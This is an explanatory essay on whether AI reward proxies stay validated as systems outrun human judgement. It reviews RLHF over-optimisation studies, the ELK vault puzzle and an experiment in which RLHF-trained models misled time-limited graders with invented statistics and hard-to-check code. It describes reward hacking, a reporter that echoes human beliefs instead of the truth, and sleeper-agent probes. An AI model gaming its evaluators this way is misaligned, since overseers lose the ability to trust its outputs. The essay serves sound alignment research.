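# Whether more capable AI systems outrun what people can validate

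## The claim: a proxy is validated only where people can judge

A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, first learns to predict text from a large body of human writing. Its developers then train it further to give useful answers. Nobody can write down a formula for a useful answer, so they train the model to score well on something a computer can calculate, most often the output of a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. Developers have reason to trust this proxy only for the kinds of answer on which somebody has compared it with better judgement. Researchers in AI safety disagree about what happens when a system becomes so capable that people can no longer make the comparison.

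Suppose a government department uses an AI system to write one-page summaries of long reports, such as accident inquiries and audits. Researchers call the system in training the *policy*, a term from reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for a rule that produces outputs. Given a report, the policy assigns a probability to every possible summary and draws one. The *reward proxy* is a measurable stand-in for summary quality. *Reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF, trains a policy against a proxy that developers have fitted to human ratings.

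Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, studied a small version of this task at OpenAI, with Reddit posts in place of reports, and with summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (words or pieces of words). They asked hired raters which of two summaries of the same post was better. They used roughly 65,000 such comparisons to train a reward model, which gives each summary a score. The wider the gap between two scores, the more strongly the model predicts that a person would prefer the higher-scoring summary. They then adjusted the policy by reinforcement learning so that its summaries earned higher scores. Raters preferred the summaries of a policy trained this way, with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), to human-written ones 61% of the time, against 43% for a policy ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human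 summaries.

To check its proxy, the department would have people it trusts more read some summaries carefully, then see whether the proxy ranks the summaries the same way. The more trusted judgement is called a *gold label*, though it can still be wrong. In the Reddit project, raters agreed with the researchers on 77% of a sample of comparisons, and the researchers agreed with one another on 73%. The outputs on which a proxy has shown agreement with gold labels make up its *validated region*, which people can enlarge by testing the proxy on other kinds of output. Stiennon and colleagues trained their reward model only on Reddit posts, then tested it on summaries of news articles, where it matched raters' preferences 66.5% of the time, about as often as raters matched each other (66.9%). The test presumably didn't change the proxy's accuracy on news summaries, but it gave people grounds to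 include them in the validated region.

A *checkable output* is one that a competent person, with the time and tools allowed, can judge correctly at a known error rate. Whether an output is checkable therefore depends partly on those limits. A summary of a 900-page inquiry is checkable for a reader with two free weeks but may not be for a reader with ten minutes.

### When the proxy score and the gold score part

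A proxy's flaws show up when training optimises hard against it. Stiennon and colleagues trained a range of policies against an early version of their reward model, allowing some to depart much further from the starting point than others, and had raters compare the policies' summaries with human-written ones. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse while the reward model kept predicting that people would like them. Eventually, its scores were negatively correlated with people's preferences. This is *over-optimisation*, an instance of Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

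Measuring the effect precisely takes many human ratings, which are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this expense by treating the scores of a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, as the truth. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, kept a tenth for testing, and trained smaller proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on the rest. They then optimised a policy against each proxy in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. Throughout, they also scored the same answers with the gold model.

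The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, then levelled off and fell. The effect was smaller for larger proxies and for those trained on more data, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. Gao and colleagues separate two causes. The first is that part of any proxy score is noise, so the highest-scoring output is partly chosen for its noise. If the noise varies as much as true quality does, about half of the apparent gain is real. This kind of noise slows the rise in the gold score but cannot make it fall. They attribute the fall mostly to the second cause, outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the training comparisons, the proxy will score length highly everywhere, even when an answer is too long for any reader. The Reddit reward model had a similar bias. When someone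 improved a summary by shortening it, human judges preferred the new version 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time.

Gao and colleagues could draw the gold curve to its end because a gold model can score any answer, and its score is right by definition. With human gold labels, the curve would stop, or stop meaning anything, wherever people could no longer judge the answers. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that their setting leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people actually intend.

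*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern for methods that learn from comparisons without a separate reward model. It uses the preferences of GPT-4, an OpenAI model, in place of gold labels.

The obvious remedy is to keep collecting human judgements as the policy changes. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) tested this on summaries. It compared a policy whose reward model was repeatedly retrained on fresh human judgements with one whose reward model was trained only on judgements of the original model's summaries. Raters preferred the first policy 71% of the time. New labels let validation follow the policy as it changes, for as long as people can supply them.

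### What the statistics of shift measure

Between rounds of labelling, developers can watch a *distribution-shift statistic*, a number that measures how far new outputs differ from those on which they tested the proxy. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, of the trained policy from the policy it started as:

KL(new ‖ start) = Σ P_new(x) × log [ P_new(x) / P_start(x) ]

The sum runs over every possible output x. It averages the logarithm of how many times likelier each output has become, weighted by how often the new policy produces that output. If training has changed nothing, KL is zero. Best-of-n sampling has a KL of about 6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms) when n is 1,000, and about 10 when n is 60,000. In RLHF, developers commonly subtract a multiple of KL from the reward, which keeps the policy close to familiar kinds of output.

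KL does carry information about over-optimisation. Writing d for the square root of KL, Gao and colleagues found that under best-of-n sampling the gold score follows the curve d × (α − βd), which rises, peaks at d = α/2β, and then falls. They chose this form using runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they extended n to 60,000. The curve could therefore help predict how far to optimise a proxy, but α and β differ from proxy to proxy and had to be estimated from gold scores.

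*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proves for a simplified model that the attainable gain in true quality grows only as the square root of the KL budget (the permitted distance from the starting model) or of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. The useful KL budget therefore grows with the logarithm of the number of labels, so collecting ten times as many comparisons raises it by the same amount however many there were before. The paper's experiments, with up to 300,000 comparisons, closely fit the predicted dependence on the number of labels. Here too a model supplied the gold labels, this time one with 70 billion parameters, and the paper leaves a test with human preferences to later work.

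A small KL can also be misleading. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study proxies with heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the chance of an overestimate falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. They prove that some policies can then earn an arbitrarily high average proxy score, at a KL arbitrarily close to zero, with no gain in true quality. Suppose the starting policy writes a certain garbled summary once in ten million attempts, and the proxy wrongly scores it at a million. A new policy that writes it once in a hundred thousand attempts, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average proxy score by about ten points at a KL of less than a ten-thousandth of a nat. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed. They show that a KL penalty works as intended when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, though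 they doubt that real errors are independent. Their theorem is a reason not to treat low KL as a guarantee, but it is not evidence that present-day summarisers misbehave in this way.

Another option is to train several reward models and measure how much they disagree. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 for each task and model size, varying only the random seeds. All 25 were about equally accurate on familiar comparisons but diverged on the outputs of a policy after RLHF, so disagreement is a sign that the policy's outputs have shifted. Combining reward models also helped. In one test on Reddit summaries, those selected by the average score of five models beat the starting policy's 90% of the time, as scored by a larger reward model, compared with 85.3% for those selected by a typical single model.

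However, all the members shared some errors, and on those they agreed. Training for helpfulness raised the share of answers in list form to about half, compared with about 8% in the human-rated data. Training for summary quality doubled the length of the summaries. Training for factual accuracy produced short summaries with few figures, presumably because a summary without figures cannot get one wrong. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes a similar failure with a panel of models as evaluators, in which the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell. The fall was detectable because GSM8K comes with an answer key.

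Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove a general version of the limit. Each judge's score can be written as the true quality of an output plus that judge's error. If one summary were truly two points worse and every judge overrated it by two points more, the scores would be the same, and so would the disagreement among the judges. No calculation on the scores can therefore distinguish the two cases. Doing so takes an outside measure of quality or an added assumption about the errors. KL has the same limitation, because its formula contains only two probabilities for each output and no term for the output's quality.

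### The argument in steps

The argument that a proxy is validated only where people can judge has five premises.

1. Nobody can validate a reward proxy on a class of outputs without gold labels for outputs of that class.
2. Gold labels come, in the end, from human judgement.
3. Human judgement fails beyond some degree of difficulty.
4. The stronger the policy, the more of its outputs lie beyond that degree.
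5. Distribution-shift statistics do not measure whether a judgement is right.

If all five hold, a strong enough policy leaves the validated region, and no statistic shows when it does. This conclusion is about what people can know, since a proxy may still be accurate outside that region. But two models can agree on every output people can check and differ on the rest, and then no checkable data will distinguish them.

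The premise about stronger policies has less direct evidence than one might expect. Gao and colleagues compared policies of 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and thought the larger one's gold score might peak much sooner, but both peaked at almost the same KL. They tried only those two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate a proxy actively. Their gold model could also score every output, so the experiment could not show outputs exceeding what a human can judge. The task matters too. Even a far stronger policy that summarises forum posts in 48 tokens writes summaries that anyone can check against the post. Strength starts to matter when people hand over work that they could not have done, or checked, themselves.

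### Three ways in which people fail to judge

"Beyond some degree of difficulty" covers only one of the ways in which human judgement gives out, and the remedies differ.

An output can be too hard for people to judge. A summary of a scientific assessment may misstate a statistical result in a way that only a specialist would notice, and at the edge of a subject perhaps no specialist would. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of training methods, observes that evaluators may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. Hiring more raters of the same ability does little to solve this problem.

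There can also be too much output to check, even if people can judge every page. The department may receive four hundred summaries a day that look sound and have only two people to read them. Yang and colleagues note that direct human evaluation becomes more costly as models write longer chains of reasoning and take more steps in a task. Adding readers or checking a sample does help with this problem.

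Training can also shape an output to persuade. A policy rewarded for approval moves toward whatever earns it, and the appearance of quality may earn it as readily as quality does. Gao and colleagues cite a robot hand that learned from human feedback to only appear to grasp a ball, which required no intent to deceive. This is the most awkward case for anyone relying on statistics, because the ratings stay plentiful and confident but are wrong in the same direction. More data averages out scattered mistakes but not those that all the raters share. In one series of experiments, Aouad and colleagues added chance to the labelling, which flipped close calls most often. About a third of the labels then differed from the gold model's own ranking, yet the gold score still rose with more data along much the same curve.

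### The disputed premise, and the replies

Most of the disagreement is over the second premise, that gold labels ultimately come from human judgement. A program passes or fails its tests, an experiment has a result whether or not anyone predicted it, and a computer can check every step of a formal proof that no mathematician yet understands. Yang and colleagues arrange the sources of reward in levels, starting with a human verdict on each output. Execution results, formal acceptance and game outcomes are two levels up, where human judgement is no longer the main means of scoring each new output. They add that people may still have written the tests, the rules or the reference answers.

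So people judge the *specification* instead, the exact statement of what an output must satisfy to pass. A defender of the premise will say that this is still human judgement and can still be wrong. A critic will answer that a person can take their time checking one specification and then apply it to a million outputs. How much this helps depends on the task. A program could confirm that every figure in the department's summary appears in the report, but a reader still has to judge whether the summary conveys what matters in the report.

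Two optimistic replies accept that unaided human judgement fails at some point but hold that validation can continue beyond it. The first is to give the evaluator help from AI, which Stiennon and colleagues suggested for tasks whose results people cannot easily evaluate. This is a form of *scalable oversight*, the family of methods meant to keep supervision reliable when the supervised system is stronger than its supervisor. The second is to infer from the outputs that people can still check, in the hope that what a policy learns on those carries over to the rest. A third response accepts the argument and would limit advanced AI to work whose results people can check.

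## The vault puzzle: two models that agree wherever people can check

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) described a thought experiment about two models that agree wherever people can check them and differ elsewhere. They wrote it for the Alignment Research Center, which was looking for training methods that would keep working however capable AI systems became.

### A diamond, a camera and a reporter

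A vault holds a diamond. The building has so many sensors and motors that nobody knows how to use them all against a clever thief, so the owners let an AI system operate them. One part of the system, the *predictor*, takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. Most sequences are too complicated for a person to follow, but a person can watch the predicted footage and say whether it looks good. The owners train a model on those judgments, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage the model scores highly.

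The verdict model is a proxy for what the owners want, and the search looks for plans that score well on it. Some of those plans keep thieves out. Others let a thief swap the diamond for a copy, or put a picture of the diamond in front of the lens. The footage looks equally good either way, so the verdict is the same. More cameras would help for a while, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sophisticated enough plan could defeat those too and the owners would always be trying to keep up with their own security system.

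The proposal is to ask the system instead. If the predictor correctly forecasts that the footage will show a diamond because someone is about to cover the lens with a picture, then something in its calculation must track the picture, and the forecast must depend on it. In this limited sense, the predictor "knows" about the picture. So the owners add a second component, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" They train it on easy cases, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious, and hope that it will answer hard questions in the same way.

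Two different reporters would answer every easy case correctly. The *direct translator* finds the part of the predictor's calculation that corresponds to the diamond and puts it into words. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the direct translator finds the diamond in the thief's bag and answers no. The *human simulator* takes only the footage and the actions from the predictor and works out what a person would conclude from them, so it answers yes if the footage shows a diamond.

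### What training rewards

Suppose the owners ask people 1,000 yes-or-no questions, showing them the footage and the sequence of actions for each. People label 900 correctly. The other 100 involve plans too intricate to follow, and people mislabel 60 of those. Suppose also that the predictor's calculations contain the right answer to all 1,000 questions, that the direct translator always gives that answer, and that the human simulator always gives the people's label.

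| Questions | Wrong labels | Direct translator differs from label | Human simulator differs from label | Human simulator is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900 that people can judge | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 100 that people cannot judge | 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Training adjusts the reporter to match the labels. The human simulator matches all 1,000 labels and the direct translator matches only 940, so training penalises the direct translator on the 60 questions where it is right and the people are wrong. If the owners drop the 100 hard questions, both reporters match all 900 remaining labels, and the result depends on which reporter training reaches more easily.

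Cleaning up the labels helps, though perhaps not enough. Christiano and colleagues estimate that if a truthful reporter takes 10,000 examples to train, an error rate well below one in 10,000 is tolerable, provided the training method would favour the direct translator on perfect data. The rate in the example is 600 in 10,000. They suggest counting an answer as wrong only when a person is confident that another answer is better, and training an AI critic to point out how the person might be mistaken. If the critic persuaded people to withhold judgement on all 60 questions, the direct translator would no longer be penalised, but the two models would still fit the labels equally well.

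Whether the labeling errors are systematic or random also matters, because a reporter can learn only systematic ones. People guessing at 100 yes-or-no questions would get 60 or more wrong only about 3% of the time, so 60 wrong labels suggest that something is systematically misleading them. If 30 of the labels were wrong at random, no reporter could predict which 30, and its best guess at each label would be the true answer.

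Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, draw this distinction in a formal version of the puzzle. They consider agents that earn the most reward possible however their surroundings change. They prove that if the evaluator makes learnable mistakes during training, every such agent gives the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones. If the mistakes are random, the incentive to be honest may remain.

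### What a statistic can show

Suppose training produces the direct translator in one case and the human simulator in the other. The inputs x₁ to x₁₀₀₀ (footage, actions and question) are the same in both cases. A distribution-shift statistic on those inputs, such as the average length of a plan or a distance from earlier inputs, is a function S(x₁, …, x₁₀₀₀). It has the same value in both cases, so the owners cannot use it to learn which reporter they have. The answers to the 900 easy questions don't help, because both reporters give the same ones, and the predictor's internal activations don't help, because both reporters read the same predictor.

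A statistic may still reveal the failure, because hard questions often look unusual. The plans may be longer, the subject unfamiliar, or the predictor's activations far from their normal range. If a novelty detector flagged 150 of the 1,000 questions, including 50 of the 60 with wrong labels, a third of the flagged labels would be wrong, compared with about one in 85 of the others. It would then make sense to send the flagged questions to better judges.

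But only somebody who already knew which labels were wrong could calculate those rates. The detector flags the same 150 questions whether 50 of their labels are wrong or none are. It also misses ten wrong labels on questions that look ordinary. Similar misses are to be expected in the vault, because a plan that fools the camera makes the footage look like that of a quiet night. The actions may look ordinary too. Christiano and colleagues' example is repeatedly accessing one location in a computer's memory, which seems harmless but can corrupt neighbouring locations and, through them, the camera feed.

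Other statistics could, in principle, distinguish the two reporters. The reporters calculate their answers differently, so they may differ in size, speed, and which parts of the predictor they read. They also answer the hard questions differently, and a pattern across many of those answers might identify one of them. The argument from identical inputs therefore applies only to statistics on the inputs, the predictor, and the answers that the two reporters share.

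It also assumes that nobody can find out the truth in another way. Friedl and colleagues give the example of Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus before Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. A jeweller could similarly test the stone to settle a question that the footage leaves open.

The last condition concerns the training method. Friedl and colleagues prove that even if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training, a method that does not distinguish between equally successful agents may still produce one that copies the evaluator, if the evaluator would err somewhere outside the training cases. Their example is a model that learns from an engineer's verdicts on whether code is correct. If every verdict in training is right, predicting correctness and predicting the verdict give the same answers there, but they give different answers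 on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

The theorem rules out certainty but does not establish how likely the bad outcome is. Real training methods favor some models over others that fit the data equally well, and strong models have sometimes outperformed the weaker supervisors whose labels they learned from. The proof also assumes that the agent and the people describe the world with the same variables. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that this sets aside part of the original problem.

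### Why several models can share one mistake

The owners could train five reporters and look for disagreement, but this may not reveal errors if all five learn from the same 1,000 labels, because training would reward each of them for reproducing the 60 wrong ones. Five human simulators would agree on every question and be wrong together on 6% of them. If the reporters instead made independent mistakes, each on 6% of the questions, all five would be wrong together on fewer than one in a million questions.

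Eisenstein and colleagues ran into this problem with list-like answers and overlong summaries. Such errors can begin in the human comparisons. When people compared summaries of Reddit posts, the ones they preferred were on average slightly longer than the ones they rejected and copied slightly more from the post. Each reward model learned both tendencies. After training against the ensemble, the longest passage that summaries copied from the post had doubled in length.

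Eisenstein and colleagues explain this by noting that disagreement among an ensemble's members is a fair guide to uncertainty near the boundary between preferred and rejected answers, where the members have many examples to learn from. Far from those examples, the members may all extend the same trend, and training a policy for high scores pushes it toward that region.

The same problem affected the measurement of the results. Eisenstein and colleagues scored their policies with a larger reward model trained on the same comparisons, and also with PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not seen them. PaLM 2's scores showed more over-optimisation than the larger reward model's, with policies winning fewer comparisons as they moved further from their starting point. The larger reward model had learned from the same labels and apparently missed some of the same faults.

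More varied ensembles did better. The five models whose average won 90% of comparisons in the Reddit test had each been trained separately on general text first. Five models that shared that stage won 87.3%. *UMM-RM* (2025), a paper on combining reward models, describes later work in the same direction, including more efficient ways to build varied ensembles and averaging the parameters of models trained under different conditions. It also cites work that stresses diversity in the reward signals themselves, which seems the most relevant to the vault because the other methods vary the models but leave the 60 wrong labels unchanged.

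Christiano and colleagues also recommend ensembles, but they combine the answers differently. They would train reporters in as many ways as possible and treat a plan as dangerous if any one of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well on easy questions and badly on hard ones has probably failed by saying what a person would say. An alarming answer that no person would have given therefore deserves attention even when four other reporters disagree, whereas averaging would hide it. The rule fails if developers have rewarded any reporter for raising alarms or simply for disagreeing with the others, or if no reporter detects the problem.

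### Proposed remedies and the cases against them

Christiano and colleagues test training methods with a game in which a "builder" proposes a method and a "breaker" looks for a possible world where it fails. One coherent failure is enough to reject the method, however unlikely that world may be, so the cases below are not predictions.

One family of remedies improves the labels. A person could operate the vault, try to fool other people, and then label the outcome herself. Suppose there are a hundred software weaknesses she might exploit, and she uses number 9. An observer who checks only numbers 12, 17 and 90 would see nothing wrong, so a reporter that copies the observer would contradict her label. The breaker responds with a reporter that simulates a more thorough person, one who checks all hundred. That reporter would match her labels but still miss an attack that relies on physics no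 human understands.

The builder could then use AI assistants to extend what people understand. Even if the assistants are honest and work as well as anyone could hope, they may cost far more to train than the predictor did, because predicting something and explaining it are different tasks. Christiano and colleagues compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could explain why a protein folds as it does. The explaining model might be much more expensive. Within any competitive budget, the predictor could then contain knowledge that the assistants had not yet reached.

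A more speculative remedy, *imitative generalization*, would search directly for the changes to people's picture of the world that most improve their predictions. This could close the gap in knowledge, but the picture that best predicts the footage might describe matter in unfamiliar terms, with no mention of diamonds or thieves. People who adopted it could forecast the footage without being able to say whether the diamond was there. Christiano and colleagues call the task of matching such a description to people's own *ontology identification*, and most of their work concerns it.

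The other family leaves the labels alone and tries to favour the direct translator by how it computes its answers. Training could penalise size, since a human simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, while a direct translator needs only a kind of dictionary. But the dictionary grows with the predictor. If the predictor describes the room in terms of atoms or fields, the definition of "a person is in the room" may eventually be longer than a model of a person. A penalty on computing time faces a similar objection, though Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about it because they cannot rule out a set of training questions on which direct translation would be reliably faster.

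Another idea relies on the order of events. In the predictor's calculation, the theft may come well before the final footage, so training could penalise reporters that wait for the footage. In the breaker's counterexample, the thief tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if he can do so undetected. Once the camera is compromised, a fast reporter can work out that nobody will ever believe in a theft and answer "no theft" before the theft takes place.

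One remedy is to look for odd patterns across many answers. Suppose that whenever the vault takes a certain harmless-looking action, there is a 49% chance of camera tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. The footage then shows a diamond about half the time. A person who doesn't know what the action does thinks tampering and a successful defence each have a 1% chance, so they consider them equally likely explanations whenever a diamond appears. The human simulator therefore puts each at 25%. The odd pattern is that it almost never reports both, although two unrelated events at those rates would coincide about 6% of the time. The direct translator gives 49% and 1%, and treats the two events as unrelated.

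A trainer who doesn't understand the action could still penalise the human simulator's pattern, a statistic computed on answers to hard questions that distinguishes the reporters. The breaker replies that a reporter could learn to produce whatever pattern the trainer expects, perhaps without much difficulty. Christiano and colleagues suspect that some such strategy always exists but say their argument is far from watertight. At the time, Christiano put the chance that the problem is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

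### Progress since

Friedl and colleagues present their formal statement as groundwork for other people's proposals and offer no solution themselves. Experimenters have built small versions of the vault in which they know the truth. For *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* (2023), Mallen, Brumley and colleagues trained language models to make systematic errors in certain contexts, for example whenever the name "Bob" appears. They then fitted linear probes, simple formulas that read an answer from a model's internal activations. According to *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026), probes in the middle layers often recovered the right answer whatever the model's output was. *MechELK* (2026) adds a test of whether the features a probe relies on contribute to the model's answers, and claims 34% fewer false positives than direct probing.

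These results are encouraging for cases in which a simple formula can find the truth. Christiano and colleagues had acknowledged that if one neuron recorded whether the diamond was present, the owners could look at that neuron. Their hard case is a predictor whose equivalent of "diamond" is a very complicated function of its internal workings. A planted error triggered by a name does not obviously resemble that case.

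Another approach uses no human labels. An earlier method searched a model's activations for something that behaves like truth, using only the rule that a statement and its negation should not both be true. Critics found that it often missed the model's knowledge because other prominent features could pass the same test. A human simulator's answers might pass it too, since people rarely assert both a statement and its negation. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) claims to present the first method without human labels that matches or exceeds human supervision across a range of tasks, including training a general-purpose assistant. Ignoring human labels removes the penalty they place on truthful answers. But checking that the results are better than human supervision still requires an answer key or a judge, and the hard questions in the vault have neither.

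*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) keeps the labels but varies their quality. It trains a model under many grades of oversight and tells it which grade applies, so that developers can later ask it to perform for an ideal evaluator. For the vault, the labels would come from people who watched for ten seconds, people who studied the plan for a week, and people in between. The reporter could learn how answers change as judges improve and extrapolate to better judges than any in the data. But the data stop at the best judge available. When asked to answer for an ideal evaluator, one reporter might answer as that judge would and another might answer truthfully, and both would fit the data equally well.

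## People grading a model trained on approval

The 60 wrong labels in the vault example are an assumption. Measuring how often real people accept wrong answers requires an answer key that the graders cannot see, and measuring whether training makes this worse also requires grades on the same model before and after training. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) had both in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, which they presented at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2025. Other researchers often cite the paper as evidence that training on approval teaches a model to mislead people. Three researchers who set out to build on it later reported that much of the effect may come from faults in the paper's code.

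### Oracle, human and proxy rewards

Wen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of reward. The *oracle reward* represents what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer. It comes from experts with no time limit or from a full set of tests, and it serves as the gold label. The *human reward* is one person's verdict under a time limit. The *training reward* is a proxy that imitates the human reward.

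In many known cases of over-optimisation, people can see that the training reward has gone wrong. For example, a summariser trained on the overlap of its words with a reference text may produce summaries that score well but are barely readable, and a person who looks at them will reject them. Wen and colleagues looked for a worse case, in which the policy learns to persuade people, so the human reward also rises while the oracle reward stays the same. They call this *unintended sophistry*, to distinguish it from experiments in which researchers deliberately train or instruct a model to deceive.

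### The experiment

For a reading task, Wen and colleagues used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages of around 5,000 tokens. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had determined the right answers. Wen and colleagues cut each question down to two options, the right one and the most tempting wrong one, and the policy had to choose one and argue for it. For programming, they used APPS, a set of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

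The researchers used reinforcement learning to train two open models with about seven billion parameters each. The reading policy had two alternative proxies. The task-specific proxy learned from people's verdicts on answers and arguments of the same kind, and the general proxy learned from ChatbotArena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two chatbots.

No large set of human ratings existed for the programs, so Wen and colleagues built a proxy for a hurried human tester. Their graders had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program in a pilot, so the proxy rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. The proxy's verdicts correlated with the graders' at 0.59, nearly as high as the correlation between graders (0.63). The full set of tests correlated with the graders' verdicts at only 0.49. A developer who validated the proxy against ordinary human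 ratings would have thought it about as good as a second human grader.

Wen and colleagues hired 45 people to grade the reading answers and 20 to grade the programs, then dropped those who did badly, cheated or were careless in a practice round. The 35 remaining reading graders, hired through the freelancing site Upwork, were mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. They had the passage on screen and three minutes for each answer. The 10 remaining program graders were students of computer science or electronic engineering, who had ten minutes for each program and could run it on their own tests. Graders earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, the researchers sampled 250 questions and had graders judge outputs from before and after the training, without telling them which was which.

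Correctness barely improved in any of the three settings. The other measures moved a good deal:

| Setting | Rise in approval (points) | Graders' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific proxy | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general proxy | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

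The *false positive rate* is the share of wrong outputs that graders accept as right. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, about 100 per setting, so a change in which questions the policy failed cannot explain the rise. In the first setting, graders choosing between two answers ended up wrong 58.5% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing at random.

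The graders kept up their effort after the model's training. They used their full three minutes on the reading answers, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The error rate rose for most graders in each setting (71% in the first, 76% in the second and nine of the ten programmers in the third), though with so few programmers the third result only just reached statistical significance.

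The outputs suggest how this happened. Before training, the reading policy sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, and graders noticed. After training, it stuck to one argument and supported it with invented statistics or selective quotation. The trained programming policy wrote tangled code with fewer helper functions and made fewer of the boundary errors that graders look for first. One of its wrong programs passed 26.8% of the APPS tests but every test the grader wrote. The untrained policy's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the APPS tests but failed the grader's first test.

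A control experiment supports the view that the proxy was the cause. Wen and colleagues also trained the policies directly on the oracle reward and had people grade 160 of the same questions. Correctness went up, and the false positive rate rose much less than with the proxy. On the reading task, graders often found the arguments unconvincing and chose "unsure", presumably because the reward depended only on the answer. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024) describes a similar side effect in school mathematics, where a policy trained only for correctness wrote solutions that people with limited time found hard to evaluate.

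Finally, they tried a probe that earlier researchers had built to detect the bad outputs of a "sleeper agent", a model trained to write flawed code when its prompt contains a trigger. The probe had scored 99.3% on the sleeper agent, on a scale where guessing scores 50%. On the policy trained by RLHF, even an improved version did little better than guessing.

### What the re-analysis found

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll published *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* in the blog post track of ICLR 2026. They began by rerunning the reading task with the general proxy, and at first they got the published pattern, in which the proxy score rose while accuracy fell slightly. But the trained policy gave the same letter on about 98% of questions. The starting policy that Wen and colleagues had released already answered B in 88.5% of cases.

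The code was cutting the stories short, so the policy received at most 482 tokens of text, about a tenth of an average passage. Chandna and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, the full and shortened versions and asked whether the shortened one contained enough to answer the question. It judged that 86 to 88% of the shortened versions did not. GPT-4o can be wrong, but it chose the right answer from the full stories more than 90% of the time, so the estimate is unlikely to be far off. The policy could therefore do no better than guess on most questions.

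The reward model had even less information. It saw the question, the two options and the policy's argument, but none of the story, so an argument that misquoted the story could score as well as one that quoted it faithfully. Training therefore couldn't teach the policy to be right, only to make its arguments sound better. The main text of the original paper doesn't mention this. A table in its appendix omits the story from the reward model's inputs, but it also omits it from the policy's inputs, although the policy received part of it, so a careful reader could not have learned much from the table.

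The programming task had a milder version of the fault. Between 30 and 35% of the problem descriptions exceeded the 384-token limit and lost their endings. The policy's own programs were also limited to 384 tokens, which may have rewarded dense code that is harder for a grader to follow. Chandna and colleagues did not rerun this task, but they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect there.

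They did rerun the reading task with the general proxy. They moved to Llama 3.1, which can take in far longer texts, gave both models the whole story, and had the policy write its reasoning before its answer. Their prompts also told the reward model which quotations matched the story word for word. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% over the training, whereas in the original experiment it went from about 52% to about 50%. The training curves in their appendix start lower, at 36%, and end at 70%. The proxy score rose along with accuracy, so the training rewarded correct answers when both models had the whole story.

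In a further run, Chandna and colleagues kept the new model and the new prompts but put the faults back, cutting the policy's stories and hiding them from the reward model. Accuracy stayed close to chance, as one would expect, but the original pattern of a rising proxy score and falling accuracy did not return. This does not fit well with their claim that the two faults entirely explain the over-optimisation in this setting. Something else they changed, perhaps the model or the written reasoning, must have mattered too. Their definition of over-optimisation is also narrow. It requires accuracy to fall, while the original paper became famous for finding higher approval with accuracy roughly flat.

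### The reply, and what is left of the result

Wen and colleagues defended their design, replying that popular training software commonly cuts long texts, though they agreed that the largest laboratories can probably afford to do without it. They had hidden the story from the task-specific reward model to imitate real supervision, in which people have no time to check every answer against a long article. The first author also pointed out that the judges in earlier research on AI debate had not seen the full text either. Chandna and colleagues answer that those judges had other help in telling whether an argument was true to the story. Wen and colleagues still think their experiment shows unintended deception, but they grant that intention comes in degrees and that others may draw the line elsewhere.

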